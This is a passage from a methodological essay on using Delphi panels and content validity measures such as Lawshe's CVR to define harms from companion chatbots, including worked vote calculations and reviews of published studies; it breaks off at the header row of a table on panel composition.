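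It is hard to tell whether practice has improved since then, because Schifano and Niederberger excluded studies that did not define consensus from their newer review. At that stage they rejected 194 of 490 papers because it was unclear either how consensus had been determined or whether the study met the basic criteria for a Delphi. Of the 287 studies in the review, 36% reported setting the definition in advance, 3% set it afterwards and 61% did not report when it was set. Percentage agreement was by far the most common measure, used in 81% of the studies, usually with a cut-off of 70%, 75% or 80%. In 12% of the studies, the reviewers could not work out which answers had counted as agreement.

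Researchers should publicly register their analysis plan before the first vote. Grant, Booth and Khodyakov (2018), in *Lack of preregistered analysis plans allows unacceptable data mining*, connect the absence of such plans with selective reporting of consensus. For a definition, the plan should state which answers count, whether neutral and "don't know" answers stay in the total, and what happens to a statement that fails.

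### How the scale changes the result

The choice of scale can matter as much as the threshold. Lange, Kopkow and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of different rating scales for the use in Delphi studies*, asked patients waiting for a knee replacement to rate 19 possible goals of the operation, such as relief from pain or greater strength. Each patient rated every goal on three scales in the same questionnaire, in random order. The table shows how many goals reached consensus in the first survey, based on 87 patients.

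| Share of patients required | Three-point scale | Five-point scale | Nine-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 60% | 16 | 14 | 18 |
| More than 70% | 15 | 9 | 16 |
| More than 75% | 14 | 6 | 15 |
| More than 80% | 11 | 1 | 15 |
| More than 90% | 4 | 0 | 11 |

At the usual threshold of 75%, the same patients agreed on 14, 6 or 15 goals, depending on the scale, because Lange and colleagues counted votes for a goal differently on each one. On the three-point scale, they counted the answer "main goal". On the nine-point scale, they counted the top three numbers (7, 8 and 9), labelled "important". On the five-point scale, they counted only "very important" and not the next answer down, "somewhat important".

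A patient who considered strength important, but not among the most important things, could therefore choose 7 on the nine-point scale and "somewhat important" on another, and only the 7 would count toward consensus. In the first survey, 93% of the patients gave strength one of the top answers on the nine-point scale, compared with 79% on the three-point scale and 61% on the five-point scale. The number of points therefore doesn't determine how easily goals reach consensus. If Lange and colleagues had also counted "somewhat important", at least as many goals would have reached consensus on the five-point scale, and perhaps many more.

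These were patients rather than trained experts, and they saw all three scales side by side, so the effect may differ in size on a Delphi panel. But the mechanism would be the same wherever researchers convert a graded scale into a yes or a no. Lange and colleagues wonder why researchers collect ratings from 1 to 9 if they only want to know whether to include an item.

It makes sense to ask experts directly whether the definition covers each case. They could choose between "covered", "not covered" and "depends on facts not given", with a separate option for those who feel unable to judge. Anyone who answers "depends" should have to say which facts are missing, so that the steering group can improve the case. A five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" mixes the verdict with the expert's confidence in it, and its middle answer could mean indifference, ignorance or real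 doubt about the case. Schifano and Niederberger likewise suggest considering whether a middle category makes sense, and offering "don't know" separately instead. However, they also cite a review of Delphi studies in histopathology, by Taze and colleagues, which recommends a longer scale of nine points with a "no opinion" option.

The order of the questions can also influence the answers. Schifano and Niederberger cite an experiment by Brookes and colleagues in which the order of topics affected the ratings of both patients and professionals. Yet only 2% of the studies that Schifano and Niederberger reviewed reported randomising any content. The chatbot study could easily randomise its cases because they don't build on one another. This would also prevent one dramatic case at the start from setting the standard for everyone.

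### Where should the threshold be?

Researchers usually justify their threshold by citing the thresholds other researchers have used. The stroke study used 75% because Diamond, Grant and colleagues had found that this was the median in earlier studies, so a description of past practice became a reason to continue it. *Establishing Internationally Accepted Conceptual and Operational Definitions of Social Prescribing* and *Towards a standardised definition of full-time culture*, the protocols of two Delphi studies on definitions in health care, both set the threshold at 80% because it was the strictest of the three values that earlier studies had mostly used (70%, 75% and 80%).

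Following precedent makes studies easier to compare, but it doesn't show how much disagreement is acceptable for a particular definition. With a 75% threshold, up to a quarter of the panel may disagree with the decision to include or exclude a case. That might be acceptable if researchers use the category to sort incidents in a database, since they can sort them again later. If the category determines whether a company has to report an incident to a regulator, the steering group might want to set a stricter rule or separately examine why those panelists disagree.

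A study can rely less on a single threshold by using bands of agreement. In *Assessing Intellectual Disability in Culturally and Linguistically Diverse Adults*, the researchers decided in advance that statements with at least 85% agreement would pass and those between 70% and 85% would go back to the panel. They treated anything lower as a divergence of opinion, and reported the statements that still lacked consensus after the third round instead of dropping them. For a definition, the bands would need to apply to both answers, so that 85% of votes for "not covered" settles a case as firmly as 85% for "covered".

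Percentages also suggest more precision than they have when a panel is small. *Expert Consensus on the Nutrition Care Process in Guatemalan Hospitals* used a threshold of 70%, with 16 experts in the first round, 11 in the second and 12 in the third. Votes are whole numbers, so consensus actually required 12 of 16 (75%), 8 of 11 (73%) and 9 of 12 (75%). The paper reports the numbers of people as well as the percentages, and other studies with small panels should do the same.

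The "within one point of the median" rule used by Saeri and colleagues would fit poorly here, because "covered" and "not covered" are not neighbouring points on a scale.

### Returning the votes and reasons

After the first vote, the panel receives controlled feedback. In 93% of the studies that Schifano and Niederberger reviewed, the experts saw a summary of the group's answers. In 46% they also saw their own earlier answers, and in 6% they saw separate results for groups such as patients and clinicians. The feedback is meant to let the experts learn from one another, but they may simply follow the majority or agree because they want the study to end.

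Barrios and colleagues provide the largest body of data on this question. Their five studies had separate panels of psychiatrists, psychologists, nurses, occupational therapists and social workers. In all, 777 experts started and 628 completed the second and third rounds. Each expert judged whether each of 160 to 184 topics was relevant to the care of people with schizophrenia. In the third round, the experts judged the same topics again after seeing their own earlier votes and the percentage of their panel that had called each topic relevant.

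Topics that at least 75% of participants had called relevant tended to gain support in the third round, while the rest tended to lose it. The odds of gaining support were 15.3 times as high for topics at or above 75% as for those below it (95% confidence interval 10.2 to 23.0). The ratio of probabilities is smaller than the ratio of odds. If, for example, support had grown for 20% of the topics below 75%, an odds ratio of 15.3 would mean that it had grown for about 79% of the others, or about four times as often.

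The experts changed only 11.2% of their ratings between the two rounds, and half of them changed fewer than 8% of theirs. Some ratings would probably have changed without any feedback. In the knee study, patients answered the same questions twice within two weeks without seeing anyone else's ratings, and they changed 12% of their answers on the three-point scale, 25% on the five-point scale and 32% on the nine-point scale. The patients had three or more options and the experts had two, so the rates are not directly comparable, but they show that the 11.2% does not measure the influence of feedback.

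The direction of the changes is more informative. Strong support became stronger, which carelessness alone can't explain. If the experts had just answered a little carelessly each time, support would have drifted towards 50%, because a topic with 90% support has many more "relevant" votes to lose than to gain. Conformity to the group is a plausible explanation for the pattern.

Other explanations are possible, though, and the study can't rule them out because every expert received feedback. The organisers had told the experts to keep the final list as short as possible while covering the most relevant needs. After going through more than 160 topics once, experts might well have cut the marginal ones on a second reading, whatever their colleagues thought. They might also have read more carefully the second time and corrected a few mistaken rejections of obvious topics. To separate these effects,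 researchers would have to give feedback to a random half of the panel and ask the other half to vote again without it.

Barrios and colleagues recommend 75% as the consensus threshold because the direction of change differed on either side of it. This is a weak reason to use 75% for a definition. Their experts were trying to keep a list short, and the turning point might have been elsewhere if they had not been. Their measure also counts any fall in "relevant" votes as a loss of agreement. But if support for statement C fell from 30% to 10%, the panel would be more united, since nearly everyone would now want to exclude the case.

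Computer simulations also suggest that measures of consensus partly reflect conformity. *Evaluation of Nine Consensus Indices in Delphi Foresight Research* (Birko, Dove and Özdemir, 2015) simulated three-round Delphi studies and varied how readily the experts followed the group. Conformity strongly affected seven of the nine indices, while the number of questions hardly affected any.

One possible safeguard is to show panellists each other's reasons instead of their votes. Meijering and Tobi (2016), in *The effect of controlled opinion feedback on Delphi features*, tested this in a real Delphi study. Some experts received summary statistics and the panellists' reasons, and others received only the reasons. Both groups changed their opinions to about the same degree. In one of the questionnaire's two sections, however, agreement developed differently between the groups, mainly because it fell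 among those who saw only reasons. More people dropped out of the group that received both.

A fall in agreement can be progress when the aim is to define a term rather than to reach consensus. For example, an expert who voted to include statement A might change her vote to "depends" after reading a colleague's comment about a man who left an abusive family and found support in a chatbot. The panel would then understand the case better, even though it agreed less.

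In the third round, Meijering and Tobi asked the experts for their preferences. The experts wanted both statistics and reasons, and tended to find the reasons slightly more useful. In a later randomised trial, which Schifano and Niederberger summarise, Meijering and Tobi found that showing experts their own earlier ratings made them change those ratings less often but had no detectable effect on the final consensus.

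This evidence suggests giving experts the reasons from both sides of each question, including those of small minorities, along with the percentages, though it doesn't establish one best form of feedback. The steering group should also publish the votes from before and after the feedback. Only the earlier vote shows what the experts thought independently, and comparing the two lets readers see how much of the consensus was there from the start.

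### Who controls the wording?

Between rounds, the steering group decides which of the experts' comments to act on and rewrites statements they found unclear. A small change in wording can reverse the result. Suppose only 55% of the panel votes to include statement A, about a user who drops friends and family for the chatbot. If the steering group adds "and regrets it", the statement might pass with 90%. But the panel would then have agreed about a different case, and it would no longer be voting on whether losing one's friends is a harm even to someone who doesn't mind.

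In the ACCORD study, the organisers sensibly treated a revised item as new if the revision changed its meaning. They also recorded every change and sent the panel a table that highlighted the new wording. A study of a definition should keep the original statement in the results even after its replacement passes, because the failure of the first version may reveal more about the definition's boundary than the success of the second.

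The steering group can also overrule the panel. One ACCORD item would require researchers to report how patients and the public were involved in a study. It received 87.5% support in the first round, 73.1% in the second and 76.0% in the third, so it missed the 80% threshold. Comments suggested that some panellists considered the item relevant only to certain topics and others disliked the terminology. The steering committee, whose members had not voted in the Delphi rounds, unanimously restored it.

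Gattrell and colleagues report this openly and justify it mainly by saying that patient participation is essential in many consensus studies. They also suggest that keeping the panel out of the final meeting was a strength, because its members might have left the item out. This argument is questionable because it judges the procedure by whether it produced the result the committee wanted. The consequences are small for a reporting checklist, where an extra item adds only a few sentences to a paper, but restoring a rejected case to a harm taxonomy would change what counts as harm, and readers would probably assume that the experts had approved it. The steering group should be free to disagree with its panel, but it should publish the decision as its own.

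In the Guatemalan study, the organisers had a milder version of the same power. They could exclude items that failed, or reformulate them and put them to another vote if they seemed clinically important. This gives some failed items a second chance, depending on someone's view of what matters.

Methodologists have paid little attention to the steering committee's role in consensus studies. *Existing guidance on reporting of consensus methodology* (van Zuuren, Logullo and colleagues, 2022) found 18 publications on how well researchers report these studies. Sixteen discussed panel composition, but none addressed the role of the steering committee.

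A few rules would limit the steering group's influence while still letting it improve bad sentences. It could send the panel a list of the cases it had decided to exclude, as the ACCORD committee did with its excluded items. It could let the experts who objected to a statement check whether the revision answers their objection. And it should put the complete definition to a final vote, since experts may accept each part and still find that the whole describes something they didn't intend.

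### Stability and agreement

Stability is the degree to which answers stay the same between rounds, and a panel's answers can be stable even when its members disagree. If the same half of the experts vote to include statement C in two successive rounds, the panel's disagreement is stable, and another round would probably not resolve it. If 78% vote to include a case in one round and 60% in the next, the apparent consensus in the first round was not stable.

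The group's percentages can also hide many changes in individual answers. Suppose 32 of 40 experts (80%) vote to include statement B in each of two rounds. These may be the same 32 people, or eight of them may have switched to "not covered" while the eight who had opposed the statement switched to "covered". In the second case, 16 of the 40 experts changed their minds, and the steady 80% is a poor guide to what the panel will think next month. To tell these situations apart, the steering group has to track each expert's answers between rounds, which it can do with anonymous codes.

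Some changes in answers are noise, so it would help to know how much to expect. In the knee study, 12% of patients overall changed their answer on the three-point scale, ranging from 2% to 26% for individual goals. Lange and colleagues took this variation as a sign that patients were uncertain about some of the goals. A statement that many experts answer differently the second time may be similarly hard to judge, or it may be badly written. Asking a few experts to answer some statements again before they see any feedback would give the steering group a baseline.

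Most Delphi studies don't check whether agreement is stable between rounds. Schifano and Niederberger found that only 9% used stability to decide when to stop. They also note that many organisers remove a statement as soon as it reaches consensus, to shorten the questionnaire, so they can't know whether the agreement would have lasted. The ACCORD organisers avoided this by requiring at least 80% agreement in at least two rounds. Four items passed in the first round and failed in the second, so the organisers classed them as unstable, revised them and put them to another vote.

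This rule tests only whether agreement lasts, so it doesn't identify stable disagreement, which is just as important for a definition because it shows where the boundary is truly in dispute. The protocol for a Norwegian study of full-time culture among nursing staff calls for reporting agreement and consistency between rounds separately, which would be the better model.

### When to stop

In Schifano and Niederberger's review, 30% of studies ended after a fixed number of rounds, 23% ended when the panel reached consensus, and 46% gave no clear reason for ending. More than half of the studies had three rounds. Diamond, Grant and colleagues had earlier found that 70 of their 100 studies stopped after a set number of rounds, and that consensus was a factor in the decision to stop in only 23.

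Continuing until the panel agrees is the riskiest option, because agreement can grow just because people leave. Suppose 28 of 40 experts (70%) vote to include a statement and 12 vote against it. If six of the opponents drop out before the next round and nobody changes their mind, 28 of the remaining 34 (82%) are in favour, and the statement passes an 80% threshold. Schifano and Niederberger cite Gargon and colleagues, who suspect that people with minority opinions may be more likely to leave. In the studies where the panel did not grow, the final round had on average 19% fewer participants than the first.

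The steering group can guard against this by comparing the earlier votes of those who left with the votes of those who stayed. It can also keep inviting people who missed a round. Schifano and Niederberger describe an experiment by Boel and colleagues in which the response rate was 61% when the organisers invited everyone to every round, and 46% when they invited only those who had answered the previous one.

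It would be better to stop when further rounds are unlikely to change the answers, whether or not the panel agrees. For the chatbot study, the steering group could plan an open first round and three rounds of voting. The panel would vote on statements with unchanged wording in rounds two and three. If the answers to a statement were stable, it would leave the survey as "covered", "not covered" or "disputed". If the steering group rewrote a statement after round two, the panel would vote on the new wording in rounds three and four. No wording would change after round three, and any statement still unstable at the end would be reported as unresolved.

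This is one round more than Schifano and Niederberger recommend, because they worry about the experts' motivation. Terwee and colleagues completed four rounds with their large panel on content validity, but a group with less time could collect the cases through interviews beforehand and use all three rounds for voting. Two votes would not be enough to test the stability of any statement that the steering group rewrites between them.

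### What to report

The ACCORD checklist has 35 items and applies to all consensus methods in health research, including Delphi studies. It covers what the published account of a study should report, and Gattrell and colleagues stress that it does not prescribe how to run one. A steering group could follow it completely and still have used leading statements and a threshold chosen for convenience, but readers could discover these flaws from the published account.

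Several of the items address the weaknesses described above. Researchers should report where the first statements came from, how they piloted them, how they presented each question, what counted as consensus and why, how they processed the responses, what feedback the panel received, and whether the steering committee took part in the panel's decisions. They should also list every item they modified or removed, and say when and why.

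Gattrell and colleagues did not intend the checklist for fields outside health, such as the social sciences, although Logullo and colleagues later suggested that it might be useful in related fields. The DELPHISTAR recommendations may suit an AI harm taxonomy better, because Niederberger, Schifano and colleagues (2024) developed them for both the social and health sciences, using a Delphi study of their own (*Delphi studies in social and health sciences*). According to *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors*, both sets of guidelines are so new that it is unclear how widely researchers will adopt them.

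For a study of a definition, the most important addition to either would be a table with every version of every statement and the votes on it in each round. Without this table, a reader who sees support for a case rise from 55% to 90% can't tell whether the experts changed their minds or the steering group revised the case.

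## What does the content validity ratio show, and what does it miss?

After a panel has voted, the steering group must decide how many votes are enough. Most Delphi studies borrow a percentage threshold from earlier studies, whereas the content validity ratio (CVR) comes with a threshold derived from probability. Charles Lawshe, an American industrial psychologist, published the CVR in 1975, when civil rights laws and court cases were forcing employers to show that their hiring tests matched the job. According to *Recalculation of the Critical Values for Lawshe's Content Validity Ratio* (Wilson, Pan and Schumsky, 2012), Lawshe feared that if the profession could not agree on what counted as evidence of content validity, courts and enforcement agencies would decide.

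Lawshe asked each panellist whether the skill or knowledge behind a test item was "essential", "useful, but not essential" or "not necessary" for doing the job. Only the "essential" votes count. If n of N experts call an item essential, then

CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

The ratio is 1 if everyone calls the item essential, 0 if exactly half do, and −1 if nobody does. It contains the same information as a percentage, since a CVR of 0.60 always means that 80% of the panel voted "essential". Wilson and colleagues regard the table that Lawshe published with the formula as his real contribution. The table lists the lowest CVR that a panel of a given size would be unlikely to reach by chance, as calculated by Lawshe's colleague Lowell Schipper.

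### Eleven votes or twelve

Suppose the steering group asks 15 experts whether it is essential that "harmful emotional reliance on a chatbot" covers the users in statements A and B. Twelve say yes to A, the user who drops friends and family, so its CVR is (12 − 7.5)/7.5 = 0.60. Eleven say yes to B, the user in lasting distress after the company changes the chatbot, for a CVR of 0.47.

The critical value is calculated as if each expert decided by tossing a fair coin. Fifteen coins can fall in 32,768 equally likely ways. In 576 of these, 12 or more coins show heads, so the probability of a statement getting at least 12 votes by chance is 576/32,768, or 0.018. This is below the conventional limit of 0.05, so statement A passes. Eleven or more coins show heads in 1,941 ways, a probability of 0.059, so statement B fails. The test is one-tailed because Lawshe wanted to know only whether support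 was higher than chance.

Experts don't vote by tossing coins, so it is more useful to treat the panel as a random sample of all similar experts and ask whether more than half of them would endorse the statement. The evidence for A and B is then nearly the same. A 95% confidence interval for support among all such experts runs from about 55% to 93% for A, and from about 48% to 89% for B. If the steering group keeps A and drops B, it treats the two statements very differently because of one person's vote.

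The test also rejects many statements that have solid support. If three quarters of all experts would endorse a statement, a panel of 15 will give it the 12 votes it needs only about 46% of the time. The table shows the same calculation for other panel sizes. The vote thresholds come from *Critical values for Lawshe's content validity ratio* (Ayre and Scally, 2014).

| Experts on the panel | Votes needed | Share of the panel | Critical CVR | Chance of passing if half of all experts would endorse the statement | Chance of passing if three quarters would |
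|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100% | 1.00 | 3.1% | 24% |
| 8 | 7 | 88% | 0.75 | 3.5% | 37% |
| 13 | 10 | 77% | 0.54 | 4.6% | 58% |
| 15 | 12 | 80% | 0.60 | 1.8% | 46% |
| 20 | 15 | 75% | 0.50 | 2.1% | 62% |
| 40 | 26 | 65% | 0.30 | 4.0% | 95% |

The critical value generally falls as the panel grows, but it rises between 13 and 15 experts because votes are whole numbers. With 13 experts, 10 votes are just enough to stay under the 0.05 limit. With 15, 11 votes are slightly too few, so the requirement is 12, which is stricter than the limit. With 16, the requirement is still 12, and the chance of passing a statement with 75% support rises from 46% to 63%. Ayre and Scally therefore point out that some panel sizes are better choices than others. A steering group with 15 experts has good reason to recruit one more.

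### The argument over Lawshe's table

The same unevenness led to a dispute about whether Lawshe's table was correct. His critical value rises from 0.75 for eight experts to 0.78 for nine, although it otherwise falls as the panel grows. Lawshe had not explained how Schipper calculated the values, and both men had died by the time researchers looked into it. In 2012, Wilson and colleagues suspected a calculation error or a misprint and tried to reconstruct the table.

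They calculated exact probabilities with CRITBINOM, a function in Microsoft Excel. For 15 experts and a limit of 0.05 it returns 11, which they took as the number of votes a statement needs. But 11 is the smallest number of votes that a panel voting by coin toss has at least a 95% chance of not exceeding, so a statement needs 12. The same mistake made the required number of votes one too low for every panel size, so the exact probabilities didn't match Lawshe's values.

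Wilson and colleagues concluded that Schipper had probably used the normal curve, a smooth approximation to the binomial distribution. Their own values from the normal curve matched his best at a limit of 0.025, half the stated 0.05, so they suggested that Lawshe had mislabeled the table. Schumsky, one of the three co-authors, recalled that many analysts of that period ran two-tailed tests out of habit, which would explain the halved limit. Wilson and colleagues then published a new table with lower critical values.

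Two years later, Ayre and Scally reproduced Lawshe's original values. For panels of fewer than 10, the values agree with exact binomial probabilities. For larger panels, they agree with the normal curve after a continuity correction, except for a difference of 0.01 at 13 experts. The correction is a half-vote adjustment for using a smooth curve to describe whole votes, and Wilson and colleagues had left it out. Lawshe's label was right. The rise in the required value between eight and nine experts was also right, since seven votes of eight is a slightly smaller share than eight of nine. Ayre and Scally advise against using the 2012 values.

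The difference changes the result for statement B. Its CVR of 0.47 passes the 2012 table's critical value for 15 experts (0.425) but fails both Lawshe's original value (0.49) and the exact value (0.60). The last two values always lead to the same decisions, because a panel of 15 cannot produce a CVR between 0.47 and 0.60. A comparison of the tables shows that the 2012 values require one vote too few at 15 of the 36 panel sizes from 5 to 40, and the right number at the other 21.

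B would also pass a Bayesian version of the test that *A review of Lawshe's method for calculating content validity* (Romero Jeldres, Díaz Costa and Faouzi Nadim, 2023) describes and corrects. This version starts by treating every level of support as equally likely, then updates on the votes. After 11 votes out of 15, the probability that no more than half of all experts support the statement is about 3.8%. The verdict on B changes with the statistical convention, even though the steering group has learned nothing new about chatbots or distress. This is a good reason to fix the convention before the vote.

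Current software still cites the 2012 paper as the authority, though at least one such program does not use its table. Alqahtani (2026), in *contentValidity*, a package for the statistical language R, credits Wilson, Pan and Schumsky with the "corrected critical values". However, the rule in its documentation is the exact binomial test, and the examples for panels of 10 and 20 agree with Ayre and Scally. The example for 40 experts gives a critical value of 0.25, or 25 votes, but the package's own rule requires 26 votes and a CVR of 0.30. A steering group can avoid most of this confusion by stating its rule as a number of votes.

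### The content validity index

Nursing researchers more often use the content validity index (CVI). Each expert rates an item's relevance from 1 to 4, and the item-level CVI is the share of experts who give it a 3 or a 4. Alqahtani lists the usual standards for an item as a CVI of at least 0.78, or unanimity if there are fewer than six experts.

The scale-level CVI summarises all the items. Researchers either average the item-level values or report the share of items that every expert rated as relevant. Suppose five experts review ten items, and four rate each one as relevant. The scale scores 0.80 by averaging but 0 by universal agreement, because every item has a dissenter. Polit and Beck (2006), in *The content validity index*, found that nurse researchers were using both methods and that it was not always clear which one a study had used.

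Neither summary suits a definition very well. If five experts unanimously endorse nine clauses and unanimously reject the tenth, both methods give 0.90, which counts as excellent for an average. If the rejected clause says six hours of daily use is enough to qualify, a definition that keeps it will still include many contented people.

Lawshe used the name "content validity index" differently, for the average CVR of the items that passed. Dropping the failed items before averaging raises the average. For statements A and B, it is 0.60 if only A is included and 0.53 if both are. Romero Jeldres and colleagues suggest reconsidering this practice and including all the items.

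### Correcting for chance

With few experts, an item can easily get a high item-level CVI by luck. Researchers have proposed several corrections based on different definitions of chance. Polit, Beck and Owen's modified kappa uses the same coin-tossing model as the CVR. It subtracts from the CVI the probability that exactly the observed number of experts would endorse the item if each tossed a coin, then rescales the result so that the maximum is still 1. With 15 experts, the correction is tiny.

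Gwet's AC1 measures how often pairs of experts agree, corrected for chance. For statement A, 66% of all possible pairs on the panel agree. The panel's 80-to-20 split gives an estimated chance agreement of 32%, so the corrected value is (0.66 − 0.32)/(1 − 0.32), or about 0.50. The next table applies the indices to both statements, treating a vote for "essential" as a rating of relevant. The cutoffs for the last three indices are the defaults that Alqahtani uses to flag weak items.

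| Index | Statement A (12 of 15) | Statement B (11 of 15) | Usual cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVR | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Item-level CVI | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Modified kappa | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.60 |

Statement A passes on three indices but fails on AC1, which measures how much the experts agree with one another, because three dissenters in 15 create many disagreeing pairs. AC1 would also be 0.50 if only three experts had endorsed A, so it is a poor test of whether to include a statement, but a useful reminder that a panel can agree to leave one out.

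Aiken's V uses the whole rating scale. It is the average rating minus the lowest possible rating, divided by the range of the scale. If every expert gives an item 3 out of 4, its CVI is 1.00 but its V is 0.67, just below the common cutoff of 0.70. If they all give it a 4, both are 1.00. V therefore distinguishes lukewarm from strong support, which the CVI does not. This distinction matters less for a boundary case, which the definition must either include or exclude, than for a questionnaire item.

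### A rubric for companion chatbots

Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) applied the CVI to definitions of harmful AI behaviour in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, which tested how chatbots respond to simulated users in a suicidal crisis. The team came from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the AI safety organisation FAR.AI. Their scoring rubric has 24 definitions: five levels of risk to the user, three levels of how well the chatbot recognises that risk, and 16 kinds of chatbot behaviour, nine of them harmful. One harmful behaviour is displacing human connection, which is close to the concern behind statement A.

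Six clinical and other professionals agreed or disagreed with each definition. The average content validity index was 0.90 for the risk levels, 0.94 for recognition and 0.95 for behaviours, so all three parts of the rubric met the standard of 0.90. Two definitions, "early signs" of risk and "substituting professional care", fell below the item-level standard of 0.80 because only four of the six professionals agreed with each. Liao and colleagues attribute the result for "early signs" to a real ambiguity about where ordinary distress ends and clinical risk begins.

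The published averages also imply that, of the other 22 definitions, 17 received unanimous votes and five had one dissenter. The universal-agreement version of the scale-level CVI would therefore be 17/24, or 0.71, much lower than 0.95. Lawshe's test requires a panel of six to be unanimous, because six people voting by coin toss would produce at least five favorable votes about 11% of the time. The five definitions with one dissenter would therefore have failed, along with the two contested ones.

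Liao and colleagues didn't need to discard the seven definitions that fell short of unanimity. With six experts, a definition that three quarters of all experts would accept has only an 18% chance of unanimous approval. The item-level results were more useful than either summary because they identified the two definitions that needed work, and the team revised the rubric in response to the experts' feedback. But a vote against the wording of "early signs" doesn't show whether the expert thought it too broad or too narrow. The experts also judged the definitions without boundary cases, which might have shown that they interpreted even the unanimously approved definitions differently.

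### More than half is a low bar

The CVR has other weaknesses as a test of a harm definition. In a large panel, a statement can pass even if many experts oppose it. With 40 experts, 26 votes are enough, even if the other 14 disagree. If all 214 experts who completed the 2025 Delphi study of AI risks had voted on a statement, about 120 votes (56%) would have been enough. The required share depends on the size of the panel, regardless of what the definition is for.

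Using a coin toss as the standard is a convention. Lawshe's form offers three answers, so someone who ticked boxes at random would choose "essential" one time in three. Wilson and colleagues tried this assumption when reconstructing the table and found that it fitted Schipper's values poorly. A one-in-three standard would make the test even easier to pass, requiring only nine "essential" votes out of 15.

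One remedy is to set the threshold above the critical CVR. For *The IMPACT framework for evaluating generative AI in critical care* (2026), 42 experts rated the parts of a proposed framework. The critical CVR for a panel of 42 is 0.29, which takes 27 votes. The researchers decided beforehand to require 0.429, or 30 votes, so that at least 70% of the panel had to consider an item necessary. They also collected separate ratings of relevance.

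This guarantees 70% support on the panel, but not among experts in general. To show that more than 70% of all similar experts support a statement, again at the 0.05 level, a panel of 15 would need 14 votes and a panel of 40 would need 34. Few boundary cases will get that much support. A steering group could reasonably accept less if it reports the interval around each result and doesn't present a narrow pass as the view of the profession. Small panels also give imprecise estimates. Alqahtani calculates that estimating a CVI of about 0.85 to within 0.15 either way takes roughly 19 to 22 experts, while the older rule of thumb in nursing is five to ten.

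These probabilities assume that the experts vote independently. In a Delphi study, only the first vote can meet this assumption. If panellists have seen that 70% of their colleagues support a statement, and some have moved towards the majority, 12 votes out of 15 are less surprising than 12 heads in 15 coin tosses. The steering group can still report the CVR of a later round as a description of the vote, but it should calculate the p-value only from votes cast before any feedback.

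### Many statements, many tests

A real definition needs more than two or three statements, and each additional one could also pass by luck. Suppose the panel votes on 20 boundary cases on which experts at large are evenly split. If the results are independent of one another, a panel of 15 has a 30% chance of passing at least one case by luck. A panel of 13 has a 61% chance, because its chance of passing any single case by luck is just under the 0.05 limit.

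The standard correction is to divide the significance threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.0025. A case would then need 14 votes out of 15. But a case with 75% support among all experts would reach 14 votes only 8% of the time, so the correction would eliminate nearly all such cases. With a panel this small, the steering group can't reliably avoid both keeping cases that passed by chance and dropping cases that most experts support. A larger panel helps, as does using the test for a first sort and then having the panel discuss the cases near the cutoff. Counting subgroups such as clinicians and users separately leaves fewer votes in each test.

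### What "essential" leaves out

Lawshe's question works better for central cases of a concept than for boundary cases. An expert may well think that the category covers the user in statement B, who is in lasting distress after the company changes the chatbot, but hesitate to call his case essential because the category would still make sense without it. If she answers "useful, but not essential", her vote counts against B as much as that of a colleague who thinks grief for a chatbot isn't a harm at all. Boundary cases are therefore especially likely to fail.

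Many researchers keep Lawshe's formula but change the question raters answer. *Development and initial psychometric evaluation of a questionnaire* (2026), about recovery after intensive care, asked 24 clinicians and former patients to rate items on a five-point scale and counted only the strongest agreement. *A Delphi Survey on the Validity and Feasibility of a Healthcare-Associated Infection Surveillance System* (2025), from South Korea, counted ratings of 7, 8 or 9 out of 9. These changes are legitimate, but a CVR of 0.50 then means something different in each study. A study of a harm definition could count votes for "covered" instead of Lawshe's "essential".

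Lawshe's method would still treat a statement that divides the experts the same as one they reject. If seven of 15 experts think the category covers statement C, on long daily use without distress, its CVR is −0.07. If only one does, it is −0.87. The method drops the statement in both cases, as would any consensus rule that counts only agreement.

Exclusion statements are a simple reply to this objection. The steering group can also ask the experts whether the category should exclude the user in statement C, and apply the same test to their answers. With 15 experts, 12 votes for "covered" would place a case inside the category, 12 votes for "not covered" would place it outside, and any other result would leave it unresolved. Because a case can now pass in either direction, the chance that an evenly split profession produces a false verdict doubles from 1.8% to 3.5%, which is still below the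 5% limit. For many other panel sizes, including 13 and 40, doubling would push the chance over the limit, and the steering group would have to require one more vote for a verdict.

A related method from organisational psychology may work better than the CVR for judging a category's boundaries. *Content Validation Guidelines*, by Colquitt, Sabey and colleagues, sets out criteria for judging whether items match their own definition (definitional correspondence) and are distinct from the definitions of related concepts (definitional distinctiveness). *Measuring AI Leadership* (2026) used this approach to develop a questionnaire about leadership in organisations that use AI. Its judges, all with doctorates, rated every item against the intended definitions and those of two to five neighbouring concepts.

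A panel on chatbot harms could do the same with cases, such as by comparing the user in statement A with the definitions of "harmful emotional reliance", "social isolation" and "loss of family and community bonds". Suppose nine of 15 judges think he fits best under reliance and five choose social isolation. The CVR for reliance would be only 0.20, and Lawshe's method would discard the case. The comparison would show that the two categories overlap, and that the drafters need either a rule for choosing between them or to let a case belong to both. The CVR can't reveal this overlap because each expert judges an item against one concept at a time.

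### Items nobody voted on

The panel can vote only on the statements the steering group gives it, however well they are worded. If no statement mentions people who spend their savings on a chatbot, every item can score a CVR of 1.00 even though the definition omits financial harm. The scale-level CVI doesn't detect this omission either, because it averages over the existing items.

Fitzpatrick (1983), in *The Meaning of Content Validity*, describes two judgements that experts should make about a test: how well each item matches the content it is supposed to reflect, and how well the items together represent that content. The CVR and CVI address only the first, so a definition can earn excellent scores and still be incomplete. Fitzpatrick preferred the term "content representativeness" for judgements about coverage. She thought test specialists had attached so many different ideas to "content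 validity" that they should stop using the term, though it has survived.

An open first round can bring in missing cases, and the steering group can ask again whether anything is missing when the panel votes. In the intensive care study, panellists could suggest additional items as well as rate the 47 they received. A CVR threshold would be the wrong test for answers about completeness. If 14 experts call the definition complete and the fifteenth describes a patient who emptied his bank account to keep a chatbot companion, the other 14 may not have thought of such a case.

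## How much does the result depend on who sits on the panel?

The mix of professions on a panel can decide whether a statement passes, even when each profession's views stay the same. Suppose that every clinician, but only two fifths of software engineers, would vote to include statement B, about the user in lasting distress after the company changes the chatbot. On a panel of 20, a statement needs 15 votes to pass Lawshe's test. If the steering group recruits 15 clinicians and five engineers, it can expect 15 + 2 = 17 votes, and B passes. If it recruits ten of each, it can expect 10 + 4 = 14 votes, and B fails.

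| Clinicians | Engineers | Expected votes for B | Engineers' votes needed to reach 15 | Chance that B passes |
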